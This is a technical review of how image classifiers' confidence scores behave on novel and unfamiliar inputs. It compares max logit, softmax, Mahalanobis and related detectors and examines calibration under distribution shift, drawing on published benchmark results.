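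Part of this pattern was predictable, however. A known image has a high top logit mostly because features with positive weights are strong, so almost anything that degrades the image will lower the logit mainly by weakening those features. A dark or grainy photograph of a known object would probably produce a similar table. The breakdown therefore shows which features account for the drop in the logit, but not that novelty has a distinctive effect.

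It also does not show that restoring the features would restore confidence. Resetting the positive presence features of image 838 to their class averages would raise that class's logit by exactly 6.232, but this follows from the arithmetic and does not show whether adding the missing patterns to the photograph would produce those feature values. Dietterich and Guyer removed familiar patterns by blurring known objects but did not try adding such patterns to novel ones.

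A higher max logit does not guarantee higher softmax confidence either. Suppose the digit classifier receives a 7 with a strong bar and a faint downstroke, with feature values of 2.5, 0.5 and 0. Its max logit is 5.5 and its confidence is 0.997. Strengthening the downstroke to 3 raises the max logit to 8, but confidence falls to 0.989 because a downstroke is stronger evidence for a 1 than for a 7. The experiment on PASCAL images explains a fall in the max logit, so its conclusions apply to softmax confidence only where the two scores rise and fall together.

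### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer also derived three predictions from the hypothesis, including that the max logit should detect novel classes better than the Mahalanobis distance, which weights the features the same way for every class. The max logit uses weights learned separately for each class, which should help if novelty shows up as the absence of a class's own features. The table gives the AUROC for separating known from novel classes, with the CIFAR and ImageNette figures averaged over five random splits.

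| Data | Known / novel classes | Max logit | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 / 10 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 6 / 4 | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easier novel classes | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, harder novel classes | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

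The max logit performed best by a wide margin on every dataset, but the Mahalanobis distance can fail for other reasons. Müller and Hein improved the Mahalanobis distance by rescaling feature vectors, without adding class-specific weights.

The result may also depend on the benchmark. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), a paper on open-set recognition, quotes published results for COMBOOD, which combines the Mahalanobis distance with distances to the nearest training examples. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, COMBOOD reached an AUROC of 0.871 on photographs of plants, compared with 0.804 for the max logit. On pictures of textures the figures were 0.970 and 0.714. The comparison is loose, because COMBOOD does more than measure Mahalanobis distance and its figures come from a separate study, but it shows that distance-based scores do not always lose. The paper also cites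 an audit that found an overlap of more than 40% between ImageNet's known classes and the supposedly novel classes in the splits behind the last two rows of the table. Known-class images in the novel group make every score look worse than it is.

Dietterich and Guyer also tested DICE in the same experiments, and the result supports the hypothesis more directly. DICE sets 90% of the class weights to zero and keeps only those with the largest positive average contributions, so no negative weights remain. It still reached an AUROC of 0.868 on CIFAR-10 and 0.815 on the easier ImageNet split, almost as high as the max logit's scores. Features that count in favour of a class were therefore nearly sufficient to detect novelty.

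Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that hiding a known object would make it look novel. In the PASCAL experiment, the max logit separated intact known objects from novel ones with an AUROC of 0.671. When they blurred the known objects, the AUROC fell to 0.540, little better than chance. The blurred objects belonged to known classes and contained nothing new except the blur, so their low scores are hard to explain as a response to novel features.

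The same prediction would follow if confidence measured calibrated uncertainty, though. A heavily blurred dog is hard to recognise, so a network that estimated its chance of being right should also give it a low score. The test helps to show whether confidence falls because of missing features or new ones, but not whether it measures familiarity or uncertainty. The starting value of 0.671 is also rather low, so Dietterich and Guyer traced the mechanism in a network whose max logit detected novelty fairly poorly.

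The remaining prediction was that if detection depends on the quality of the learned features, training on extra classes should improve it, even when those classes aren't used in the score. Dietterich and Guyer chose 10 known and 10 novel classes from CIFAR-100 and trained one network on the known classes alone and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80. They scored both networks by the max logit over the 10 known classes. The extra classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

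In the network trained on 10 classes, most features were active on 30% to 50% of the known images. In the network trained with extra classes, activation rates varied more across features, and many features responded to only a small share of images. Novel images still activated fewer features than known ones. This fits the hypothesis, but the second network also saw about nine times as many training images. The experiment had no control that added images without adding classes, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from variety and how much from quantity.

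*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) varies how familiar the unknown images are. For networks trained on handwritten digits, characters from other alphabets were harder to detect than noisy images, which share fewer strokes with digits. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, shrunken versions of unfamiliar photographs were harder to detect than crops, which break up whole objects. The paper presents both results as support for the familiarity hypothesis. Unknown images were harder to detect when they looked more like the training data, as the hypothesis predicts, but the same would be true of a detector that responded to new patterns.

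### Feature strength in larger comparisons

If novel objects activate fewer features, scores that keep the overall strength of the network's response should detect them better than softmax confidence does. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) compared many scores and training methods and concluded that the strength-sensitive scores, chiefly the max logit and energy, were generally the most reliable.

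| Test | Softmax confidence | Max logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, images from other datasets | 0.934 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| ResNet-18, novel classes | 0.889 | 0.903 | 0.903 |
| ResNet-50, changed appearance | 0.755 | 0.779 | 0.780 |
| ResNet-50, novel classes | 0.807 | 0.807 | 0.806 |

The max logit outperformed softmax confidence by 2.4 percentage points in tests of changed appearance, which used corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and birds on unusual backgrounds. On novel classes, which are the subject of the familiarity hypothesis, its lead at the larger scale was only 0.06 points, so keeping the overall level of the response brought almost no benefit. This is consistent with the hypothesis, because shorter features lower softmax confidence too.

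The same study's analysis of intermediate layers supports the hypothesis better. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded the strongest activation in each of its four blocks of layers. Images from the other six classes produced much the same activations as known images in the early blocks and diverged only in the later ones. This fits Pearce and colleagues' suggestion that unfamiliar images share edges with known images more often than they share whole parts. Photographs of house numbers showed the opposite pattern, with unusual activations in the early blocks and more familiar ones in the later blocks. The activations from an unfamiliar image can therefore become much less unusual before the network computes the features that determine the logits.

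The advantage of strength-sensitive scores also depends on training. When Wang and colleagues trained with mixup, the max logit's average AUROC on images from other datasets fell from 0.944 to 0.866, below softmax confidence at 0.878. On novel classes, the max logit still scored higher, at 0.906 against 0.891. They suggest that mixup reduces the maximum strength of the response by dividing the label between two classes.

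Rabinowitz and colleagues obtained less favourable results for the max logit when they tested five ImageNet-trained networks on four collections of unknown images. Softmax confidence had a higher AUROC than the max logit in 19 of the 20 comparisons. Hiera-H, a recent transformer, reached an AUROC of 0.835 with softmax confidence and 0.786 with the max logit on NINCO, a collection compiled specifically to exclude ImageNet's classes.

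A third score, PostMax, did better still on the same test, with 0.872. It divides the max logit by the length of the feature vector, which removes the strength of the features from the score. PostMax's developers had observed that unknown images had longer feature vectors than known ones, whereas Dietterich and Guyer, among others, found the reverse. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that feature length has no consistent relation to whether an image is known, because the typical length differs between networks and between classes. The difference between 10 and 6 active features, found in a small network trained on CIFAR-10, may therefore not hold for large modern ones.

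### What the max logit leaves out

Dietterich and Guyer find it unsurprising that networks trained only on known classes respond to missing familiar features instead of detecting novelty. They compare this to a 1970 experiment in which Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised kittens surrounded by either vertical or horizontal lines. The kittens later behaved as if blind to lines in the other direction. A network may likewise learn no features for patterns that never occurred in training. Dietterich and Guyer therefore expect only modest gains from modelling epistemic uncertainty on top of the same features. They also suggest that methods combining several networks should give those networks different kinds of features.

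However, earlier work by Dietterich's own group shows that the features contain more information about novelty than the max logit does. *A Representation Analysis of Image Anomaly Detection* (Dietterich, 2021) describes an experiment with ResNet-34 networks trained without the novel classes. The researchers then trained a second model on each network's features, using labelled examples of both known and novel classes. This model reached an AUROC of 0.905 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.776 for the max logit, and 0.789 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.717.

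The second model is not a practical detector, because it was trained on examples of the classes it had to detect. It may have learned what those classes look like rather than what novelty looks like in general. But its success shows that the features contain some information that distinguishes those classes from the familiar ones. The familiarity hypothesis describes how the max logit works, and this result shows that the max logit misses some of the information in the features.

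Outlier Exposure uses more of this information by training a network to give every class equal probability on unfamiliar images. In Wang and colleagues' small-scale tests with images from other datasets, it raised the max logit's average AUROC from 0.944 to 0.986. In their large-scale tests, training with outliers from a collection of places lowered the overall average from 0.827 to 0.789. They attribute much of the earlier success to training outliers that resembled the test outliers. It is hard to collect examples that cover everything a large classifier might fail to recognise.

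Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, proposed a method that needs no real examples of outliers. It looks for parts of an input that the network's computation leaves unexplained. They worked on anomaly detection, in which one class counts as normal and everything else as anomalous. Their familiarity score adds up the distances from an image's features to the two nearest training examples. For novelty they used a B-cos network, whose layers respond strongly only when their input points in nearly the same direction as their weights. For any given image, the calculations of such a network reduce to a single set of weights, which serves as an explanation of the output. The novelty score measures how far the input departs from this explanation:

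novelty = 1 − cos(angle between the explanation and the input)

The method rescales the two scores and adds them. It compares the explanation with the image itself to detect scratches and similar defects, and with the output of a later layer to detect unfamiliar kinds of object.

Across eight benchmarks, the combined score beat the strongest earlier general method on six, tied on one and lost slightly on one. Most differences were small. The AUROC rose from 0.894 to 0.911 when the anomalies came from the most similar class in another dataset, and from 0.864 to 0.893 for industrial defects, where a specialised method reached 0.991. Sivaprasad and Fritz also report about 40% fewer missed anomalies than with the familiarity score alone, but they set the detection threshold for each class using the correct answers, so the reduction would likely be smaller without them.

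The gains varied between classes. Performance rose from 0.78 to 0.91 when dogs were the normal class and wolves were the anomalies, but stayed at 0.83 when trucks were the normal class and pickup trucks were the anomalies. Unexplained parts of an image therefore add useful information in some cases, although a part can be unexplained because it doesn't affect the network's decision.

In their attenuation hypothesis, Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute the max logit's limits to the class weights. A classifier must ignore many features when it computes the logit for any one class, so most weights for that class are close to zero. These small weights help distinguish the known classes, but they also suppress unusual activity that could reveal an unknown input. The researchers therefore recommend that a detector use both the raw features z and the weighted features wₖⱼzⱼ that make up the logit.

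Their method, COSTARR, joins the two sets of numbers into one long vector v. It compares v with the average v of training images from the class that has the highest logit:

COSTARR score = rescaled max logit × ½ × (1 + cos(angle between v and the class average))

The max logit is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For one example ImageNet class, known images had an average max logit of 8.96, and the unknown images that the network most confidently assigned to that class averaged 8.14. The average COSTARR scores were proportionally much further apart, at 0.647 and 0.369.

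COSTARR outperformed the max logit and softmax confidence for all five networks and all four collections of unknown images. On NINCO, its AUROC was 0.816 for ResNet-50 and 0.907 for Hiera-H. Rabinowitz and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn to find out which ones mattered. They measured the results with a score that combines how well the method labels known images and how well it rejects unknown ones. The values below are for NINCO.

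| Network | Max logit | Weighted features only | Raw features only | Both, without the logit | Full COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.625 | 0.365 | 0.681 | 0.690 | 0.699 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.735 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.775 | 0.782 |
| Hiera-H | 0.706 | 0.807 | 0.809 | 0.809 | 0.812 |

Rabinowitz and colleagues see these results as strong evidence for the attenuation hypothesis, and the full method was significantly better overall than either set of features alone. But the differences between versions were tiny for the two modern networks. In two of the twelve combinations of network and image collection, the version without the logit did slightly better than the full method.

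The column for weighted features raises a more serious doubt. These features are the numbers that the max logit adds up, after small weights have suppressed some of them. For Hiera-H, comparing them with a class average raised the result from 0.706 to 0.807, and everything else in COSTARR added only 0.005, so most of the improvement came from using the pattern of contributions instead of their sum. The raw features were clearly essential only for ResNet-50. There, the version with weighted features alone did so badly partly because it also chose the class by similarity, which can mislabel known images.

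On this reading, COSTARR extends the idea of familiarity more than it replaces it. The max logit measures how much support the features give to a class, and the comparison with a class average also shows whether that support comes from the usual combination of features. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) also uses low logits as only one sign of novelty, and passes several signals to a second model that estimates the type of novelty in an image.

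Rabinowitz and colleagues interpret the COSTARR score as an approximate probability that an input belongs to a known class and has received the right label. If that were correct, a score based on feature match would also express calibrated uncertainty. Their derivation assumes that the rescaled max logit approximates the probability of the chosen class, but rescaling a number to lie between 0 and 1 does not make it a probability. Their experiments test how well the score ranks inputs and how accurate decisions are at a chosen threshold, but not whether the score is calibrated.

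## When is a network confident about the wrong things, or doubtful about familiar ones?

If confidence reflects how much better an input's features match one class than the others, it should mislead in two ways. It should be high for a novel object that has the features of a known class, like the shoe with strokes like a 7, and low for a familiar object whose features fit two classes, like the digit between a 1 and a 7. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, looked for both problems in real networks. They argue that no adjustment to the score can fix them, because training a classifier only on known classes doesn't require it to learn what separates those classes from everything else.

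### Novel objects with familiar features

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled about 95% of new images from these classes correctly. They then tested it on dogs. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks by fur or legs, which dogs also have, so it doesn't need to learn features that distinguish cats from dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes barely better than chance (AUROC 0.537).

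A network can be confident even about inputs that look little like its training data overall. In another test, a small network trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with nearly the same spread of confidence as for real trucks. Dogs apparently matched trucks well enough on the few features that distinguish trucks from cars.

Networks with two or three classes are extreme cases because they need so few features. In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) used iNat2021, a collection of photographs of 10,000 species, to train ResNet-50 networks from scratch. They trained some networks on 745 bird species and others on 1,501 insect species. They then sorted the remaining species into seven groups by taxonomic distance from the nearest training species. Species in the nearest group share a genus with a training species, those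 in the next group share only a family, and the farthest group consists of plants and fungi.

Lang and colleagues use the term "familiarity trap" for the confident mislabelling of a novel species as a similar known one. In the group of novel species nearest to the known ones, the max logit separated known from novel with an AUROC of 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. Detection generally improved with distance from the known species, but plants and fungi were harder to detect than unfamiliar animals. Lang and colleagues suggest that the networks had often seen plants in the background of bird and insect photographs. If so, a feature can be familiar without belonging to any known class.

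They also tried to weaken the trap by discouraging features that related species share. This raised the AUROC for the nearest group to 0.699 for birds and 0.766 for insects. Training that encouraged shared features gave similar values, 0.693 and 0.766, so the improvement is little evidence that shared features cause the problem. Discouraging them also made the more distant groups harder to detect.

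An attacker can create familiar features deliberately. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* used small, calculated changes to images to alter the max logit of a network with 20 known classes. Raising the scores of novel images was easy, as Dietterich and Guyer had predicted. Raising the scores of all images did little harm to the ranking of known images above novel ones, because the known images' scores rose too. But raising the scores of novel images while lowering those of known ones almost completely reversed the ranking, which originally had an AUROC of 0.83. This attack requires access to the network's parameters and knowledge of which images are novel, and the study covers only one dataset and one architecture.

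### How much the features reveal

The max logit and the Mahalanobis distance may simply use the features badly. To estimate how well any feature-based detector could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled features of both known and novel images, much as Dietterich's group had done. They then tested it on new images from the same two groups and treated its remaining error as unavoidable:

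error from indistinguishable features = 1 − AUROC of the oracle

The networks were trained on ImageNet. The novel images came from Textures (a collection of photographed patterns), iNaturalist, and a collection introduced by *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), which contains new classes but limits changes in the images' appearance. On the harder collections, even the oracle could not clearly separate known images from novel ones.

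A linear probe only approximates the best possible detector. A curved boundary might separate features that a flat one cannot, so some of the "unavoidable" error might be avoidable. The probe may also succeed by detecting the photographic style of a particular image collection rather than the novelty of its classes.

The oracle usually did far better than the Mahalanobis distance, and Li and colleagues attribute much of the gap to irrelevant features. Suppose novel images differ from known ones by three standard deviations in one direction of feature space, which adds 9 to their average squared distance from the class centre. If the detector measures only two independent directions, the squared distances of known images average 2 with a standard deviation of 2, so an extra 9 is easy to detect. With 200 directions, they average 200 with a standard deviation of 20, so the same 9 is less than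 half a standard deviation and hard to detect.

To measure this effect, Li and colleagues kept only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions in which the combined features of known and novel images varied most, choosing whichever number worked best. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions depended on the novel images. For one transformer, the 32 directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. So an engineer cannot choose the directions in advance without knowing what kind of novel images to expect.

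Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in a different signal, how a network's output features shift when parts of it are switched off. Across 19 settings with documents, text and images, a classifier trained on labelled known and novel examples reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector fitted to known examples alone closed the gap with that classifier. This is a preprint by a single independent researcher, but it suggests that the problem extends beyond the networks Li and colleagues chose.

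### Doubt about the label and doubt about the source

Softmax only compares the known labels, so Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty from out-of-distribution (OOD) uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the input comes from the same source as the training data. Either can be high while the other is low.

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, but the dataset gives each one a single label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs and compared them with images of new classes from ImageNet-OOD. The multi-label photographs had much higher average uncertainty than other ImageNet images, and scores based on the logits separated them from the new-class images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

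Low confidence on these images is reasonable if the score estimates the chance of matching ImageNet's single label, because a network that recognises both objects still has to guess which one the label names. It is a mistake only if the score is supposed to detect novelty. The result is therefore evidence against using confidence purely as a measure of familiarity, and it is compatible with calibrated uncertainty. High confidence on a dog labelled "truck" is a mistake for either purpose, because the image is novel and the label is false.

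Networks also often had low label uncertainty on novel images. For example, none of the logit-based scores separated the striped surfaces category of Textures from ImageNet much better than chance. In some of these cases, the confidence may be justified. Balachandran cites an audit that found objects from known classes in widely used collections of supposedly novel images. If a striped photograph shows a zebra, which is an ImageNet class, confidence in "zebra" is correct.

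Li and colleagues also measured how many novel images a user would accept by mistake. They set each network's threshold so that 95% of ImageNet images passed, then counted the novel images that also passed. Averaged over 14 networks and three collections of novel images, softmax confidence let 66.5% through. A score with no information would let 95% through.

The same test on text gave a worse figure. BART, a language model trained here to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, was 96.3% accurate on familiar material. When the sentences came from image captions instead, 95.6% of the examples passed the threshold, so softmax confidence was no use for detecting the change in source. However, the three labels still apply to captions, and if BART still answers well, its confidence should stay high for anyone using it to judge whether an answer is right.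 The 95.6% figure is a failure only if the aim is to detect the change in source.

### Stronger evidence for and against an answer

A network's confidence can also be wrong when every possible answer is on its list. In *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks*, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) adapted psychology experiments in which people become more confident without becoming more accurate. These experiments strengthen the evidence for and against the correct answer together, which the researchers call raising the stimulus energy.

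In one task, the network saw two overlaid striped patterns, one tilted left and the other right, and had to identify the tilt of the higher-contrast one. For a small four-layer network, the contrasts of the stronger and weaker patterns were 0.2 and 0.168 at low energy, and 0.6 and 0.575 at high energy. Both patterns were much clearer at high energy, but choosing between them was about as hard as at low energy. Two other tasks combined higher contrast with more noise or with more variation in the angles of several small patterns.

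Shekhar and Rahnev tested three types of network, training 25 copies of each for every task. They picked the contrast and noise levels so that average accuracy stayed near 70% at low, medium and high energy. Confidence rose with energy for all three types in all three tasks, and average confidence was above 0.9 in most cases.

Higher energy moved the last layer's average outputs for left-tilted and right-tilted images further apart, which on its own would make the task easier, but it also increased the spread around each average. The two effects cancelled out for accuracy, and both pushed outputs towards extreme values, which the network converts into high confidence. In the simplest case, every output doubles, so an output of 1 becomes 2 and its confidence rises from 0.73 to 0.88. No answer changes, so accuracy stays the same.

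Longer feature vectors would have the same effect. A single temperature cannot correct each energy level separately, and Shekhar and Rahnev confirmed that the differences between energy levels remained after temperature scaling.

The experiment shows that networks can have the same confidence on two groups of images but different accuracy. It is weaker evidence that confidence responds *only* to strong features, because the networks may have learned a reasonable rule from their training data. In the two-pattern task, the contrast differences in the training images were drawn evenly from 0.01 up to the contrast of the stronger pattern. A pattern at 0.6 was therefore about 0.3 stronger than the other on average, whereas the difference in the high-energy test was only 0.025. High-contrast images were usually easy in training, but the researchers selected unusually hard ones for the test.

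Shekhar and Rahnev describe earlier work by Webb and colleagues (2023) that supports this explanation. Networks trained to report confidence optimally showed the same effect, and a statistical model based on the true structure of the images predicted the networks' responses well. A network could therefore be calibrated over its full mix of training images but badly overconfident on high-energy images chosen for their difficulty.

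The networks' confidence does not resemble human confidence in every task. In a fourth task, the networks judged whether eight coloured patches were redder or bluer on average. When both the colour intensity and the variation between patches increased, the networks became more confident, whereas people become less confident.

### Proposed remedies

Li and colleagues tested several common ways to improve detection. The simplest is to combine a feature-based score with a logit-based one, so that each might catch what the other misses. Adding the Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Both scores are computed from the same features, so features that make a dog look like a cat mislead both.

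Outlier Exposure had a more serious drawback when Li and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It improved detection of new classes on most collections, though not on MNIST digits. But accuracy fell by more than 10% on familiar objects with a changed appearance, such as blurred or noisy photographs and images of the same classes from other datasets. A network trained to give low confidence on everything unusual may also give low confidence on a known object in fog, when the user would prefer a correct answer to a warning.

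Another remedy is to add an "other" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in that class but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. Like Outlier Exposure, this remedy depends on training examples that resemble the novel inputs.

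Ensembles and Bayesian methods compare several plausible networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of missing knowledge. Li and colleagues object that more training data from the known classes makes these networks more alike, so they disagree less even though novel objects still exist. They illustrated this with a Bayesian last layer that distinguished airplanes, dogs and trucks using fixed ResNet-18 features. As the training set grew, the range of plausible weights narrowed, and detection of novel objects worsened until it was close to that of a single network.

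The argument is strongest for this kind of model because enough data determine a linear layer's weights, which then apply to all inputs. A deep network whose features can also vary may fit the known classes in many ways that give different answers on other inputs. Lang and colleagues' results suggest that disagreement among networks carries some information of its own. For the nearest novel birds, disagreement among five networks had an AUROC of 0.670, compared with 0.701 for the max logit of their averaged outputs. For plants and fungi, the most distant group, disagreement did better than the max logit. Methods built specifically to measure the two kinds of uncertainty need a separate test.

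Larger networks with more varied training data were better at detecting novel images. The table shows the share of novel images that passed a threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet images. ViT-G/14 is a very large transformer whose features were learned from internet images.

| Network | Novel images | Passed by softmax confidence | Passed by max logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-OOD | 77% | 80% |
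| ResNet-50 | Textures | 66% | 54% |
| ViT-G/14 | ImageNet-OOD | 56% | 45% |
| ViT-G/14 | Textures | 48% | 34% |

Even with ViT-G/14's features, the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%. Some networks improved suddenly after training on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. Their features had then been trained on the supposedly novel classes, though those classes were still missing from the list of labels.

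Li and colleagues also considered models that estimate how common an input is in the training data. That seems closer to measuring familiarity, but a rare input is not always novel. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds, all equally common. A model that estimates the frequency of each breed will give every breed the same value, while one that estimates the frequency of dogs and cats will give cats a much lower value than dogs. Neither estimate measures the probability that an animal belongs to a species outside the training data.

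A more accurate density model can be a worse detector of novel inputs. Suppose known values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An exact model of the known values scores −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although 2 is much more likely to be novel, and its AUROC is about 0.855. A wrong model centred far below zero ranks larger values as more novel and reaches about 0.921. Li and colleagues found the same effect in ResNet-50 features. As they deliberately made their density model fit ImageNet less well, it got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD.

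### Why softmax still does well on benchmarks

Despite these failures, softmax confidence often performs well. Li and colleagues themselves call it highly competitive, even on newer benchmarks. *ImageNet-OOD* compared nine detectors on six datasets and 13 architectures, and concluded that many modern methods have no practical benefit for finding new classes or predicting errors. A user whose inputs resemble those in the benchmarks therefore has good reason to keep using softmax confidence.

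The results depend heavily on which novel images the benchmark contains. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC for softmax confidence of 0.882 on iNaturalist and 0.851 on Textures, but 0.781 on NINCO and 0.689 on SSB-hard, whose classes are deliberately close to those of ImageNet. In the same comparison, softmax confidence averaged 0.810 over five collections, lower than the 0.872 for the more complex Mahalanobis distance.

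Easy benchmarks also mix new classes with new kinds of picture. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that conventional ImageNet tests mainly use large shifts of both kinds, and that some smaller ones no longer distinguish between good methods. When *ImageNet-OOD* compared images at a similar distance from ImageNet, modern detectors were better at flagging artistic versions of known objects than photographs of new ones. They responded strongly to changes in appearance even when the network was untrained. A high benchmark score can therefore come partly from detecting an unusual style.

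*Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) covers more of the kinds of images a deployed network might receive. It tests novel classes, adversarial changes, synthetic images, corrupted images and images containing several classes. But it omits images like those of Shekhar and Rahnev, in which the evidence for two known answers increases together.

Errors in a benchmark can also make a working detector appear to fail. Balachandran's detector had an AUROC of 0.326 when office memos were the novel class in a collection of scanned documents. The network and the detector had both seen memos in training, so treating them as familiar was correct. After Balachandran retrained the networks without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

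## Does calibration hold when inputs are unfamiliar?

Objects from novel classes have no correct label, but many other unfamiliar inputs do. A dog of a breed missing from the training data is still a dog, and a network that distinguishes cats from dogs may well recognise it. Researchers can check calibration on such inputs directly by comparing confidence with accuracy.

### Calibrated only on average

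Suppose a network gives every answer a confidence of 0.90. Familiar inputs make up 80% of the total, and the network answers 95% of them correctly. Unfamiliar inputs make up the other 20%, and it answers 70% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy is

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.76 + 0.14 = 0.90

Suppose a network reports 90% confidence on every input, but is right on 95% of familiar inputs and 70% of unfamiliar ones. If 20% of inputs are unfamiliar, its overall accuracy is also 90%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though its confidence is 5 points too low for familiar inputs and 20 points too high for unfamiliar ones. If the unfamiliar share grows to 60%, accuracy drops to 80% while confidence stays at 90%.

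The definition of calibration allows this because it groups answers by confidence alone. A stricter condition would also take account of the kind of input:

P(answer is right | confidence = p, input is unfamiliar) = p

with the same requirement for familiar inputs.

An engineer can often tell that an input is unfamiliar without knowing its label, and could use that knowledge to correct the confidence. Grouping answers by familiarity therefore differs from splitting them into right and wrong ones, which gives groups with different accuracy for any imperfect set of answers but requires knowing the correct labels.

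### From overconfidence to underconfidence

In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the image networks of the time were systematically overconfident. Temperature scaling was the simplest and most effective of the corrections they compared. Later studies confirmed the overconfidence and found that it got worse when test images differed from the training data.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer ImageNet classifiers (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) were more accurate than three older ones but underconfident on familiar images. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 0.016 and 0.021, respectively.

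Hekler and colleagues then tested the networks on 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet, made with 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity. The older networks' ECE rose with severity, as earlier studies had found, but the newer networks' ECE fell. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of photographs, the ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for newer ones.

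The ECE fell on unfamiliar images because the newer networks had started out underconfident. As severity increased, their accuracy fell more than their confidence, which partly cancelled that underconfidence. The improvement therefore does not mean that these networks judge unfamiliar images better than familiar ones.

The pattern may not extend beyond ImageNet either. Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers on four medical image datasets, regardless of model generation.

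### One temperature for two groups

Temperature scaling cannot calibrate the network on both groups in the invented example, because each group needs a different temperature. Suppose the network chooses between two classes, so a confidence of 0.90 corresponds to a gap of 2.20 between the logits. The gap must be 2.94 to match the 95% accuracy on familiar inputs, which requires a temperature of about 0.75. It must be 0.85 to match the 70% accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, which requires a temperature of about 2.6.

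| Inputs | Accuracy | Original confidence | Confidence at T = 0.75 | Confidence at T = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Fitting the temperature on familiar data gives 0.75, which corrects confidence on the familiar group but widens the gap between confidence and accuracy on the unfamiliar group from 20 to 25 points. Fitting it on the original mixture gives 1, which changes nothing, because average confidence already equals accuracy there.

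With more than two classes, the same temperature can have different effects on two predictions that start with the same confidence. For example, a temperature of 2 lowers a confidence of 0.90 to 0.75 if one other class has all the remaining probability, but to 0.50 if nine other classes share it equally. The difference comes from how the remaining probability is spread, which may be unrelated to how familiar the input is.

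Temperature scaling worsened EVA's calibration at the two highest levels of corruption, raising its expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.018 and 0.034. This would be expected if EVA was underconfident on familiar images and the fitted temperature raised its confidence to compensate.

### Familiar and unfamiliar faces, pets and animals

Li and Hoiem (2020), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, measured calibration separately for familiar and unfamiliar images on four tasks in which the same labels apply to both.

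| Task | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face | People aged 18 to 59 | Younger and older people |
| Cat or dog | 20 dog breeds and 9 cat breeds | 5 other dog breeds and 3 other cat breeds |
| Animal group (mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians) | Half of the ImageNet classes in each group | The other half |
| Objects present in a photograph | PASCAL VOC | The same 20 kinds of object in COCO, a similar collection |

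Li and Hoiem trained ResNet-18 networks first on photographs of places and then on the familiar images. They also fitted the temperature on familiar images, and used the unfamiliar ones only for testing.

In a calibrated network, fewer than 1% of answers given with at least 99% confidence should be wrong. These confident mistakes were several times more common on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. The gender network's answers at this confidence level were 12 times more likely to be wrong if the person belonged to an unfamiliar age group.

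The table gives results for the first three tasks. The ensemble consists of ten networks whose confidences Li and Hoiem averaged.

| Task | Images | Wrong answers, one network | ECE, one network | ECE, one network with temperature scaling | ECE, ensemble with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Familiar | 2.8% | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Gender | Unfamiliar | 14.7% | 0.109 | 0.087 | 0.077 |
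| Cat or dog | Familiar | 1.6% | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
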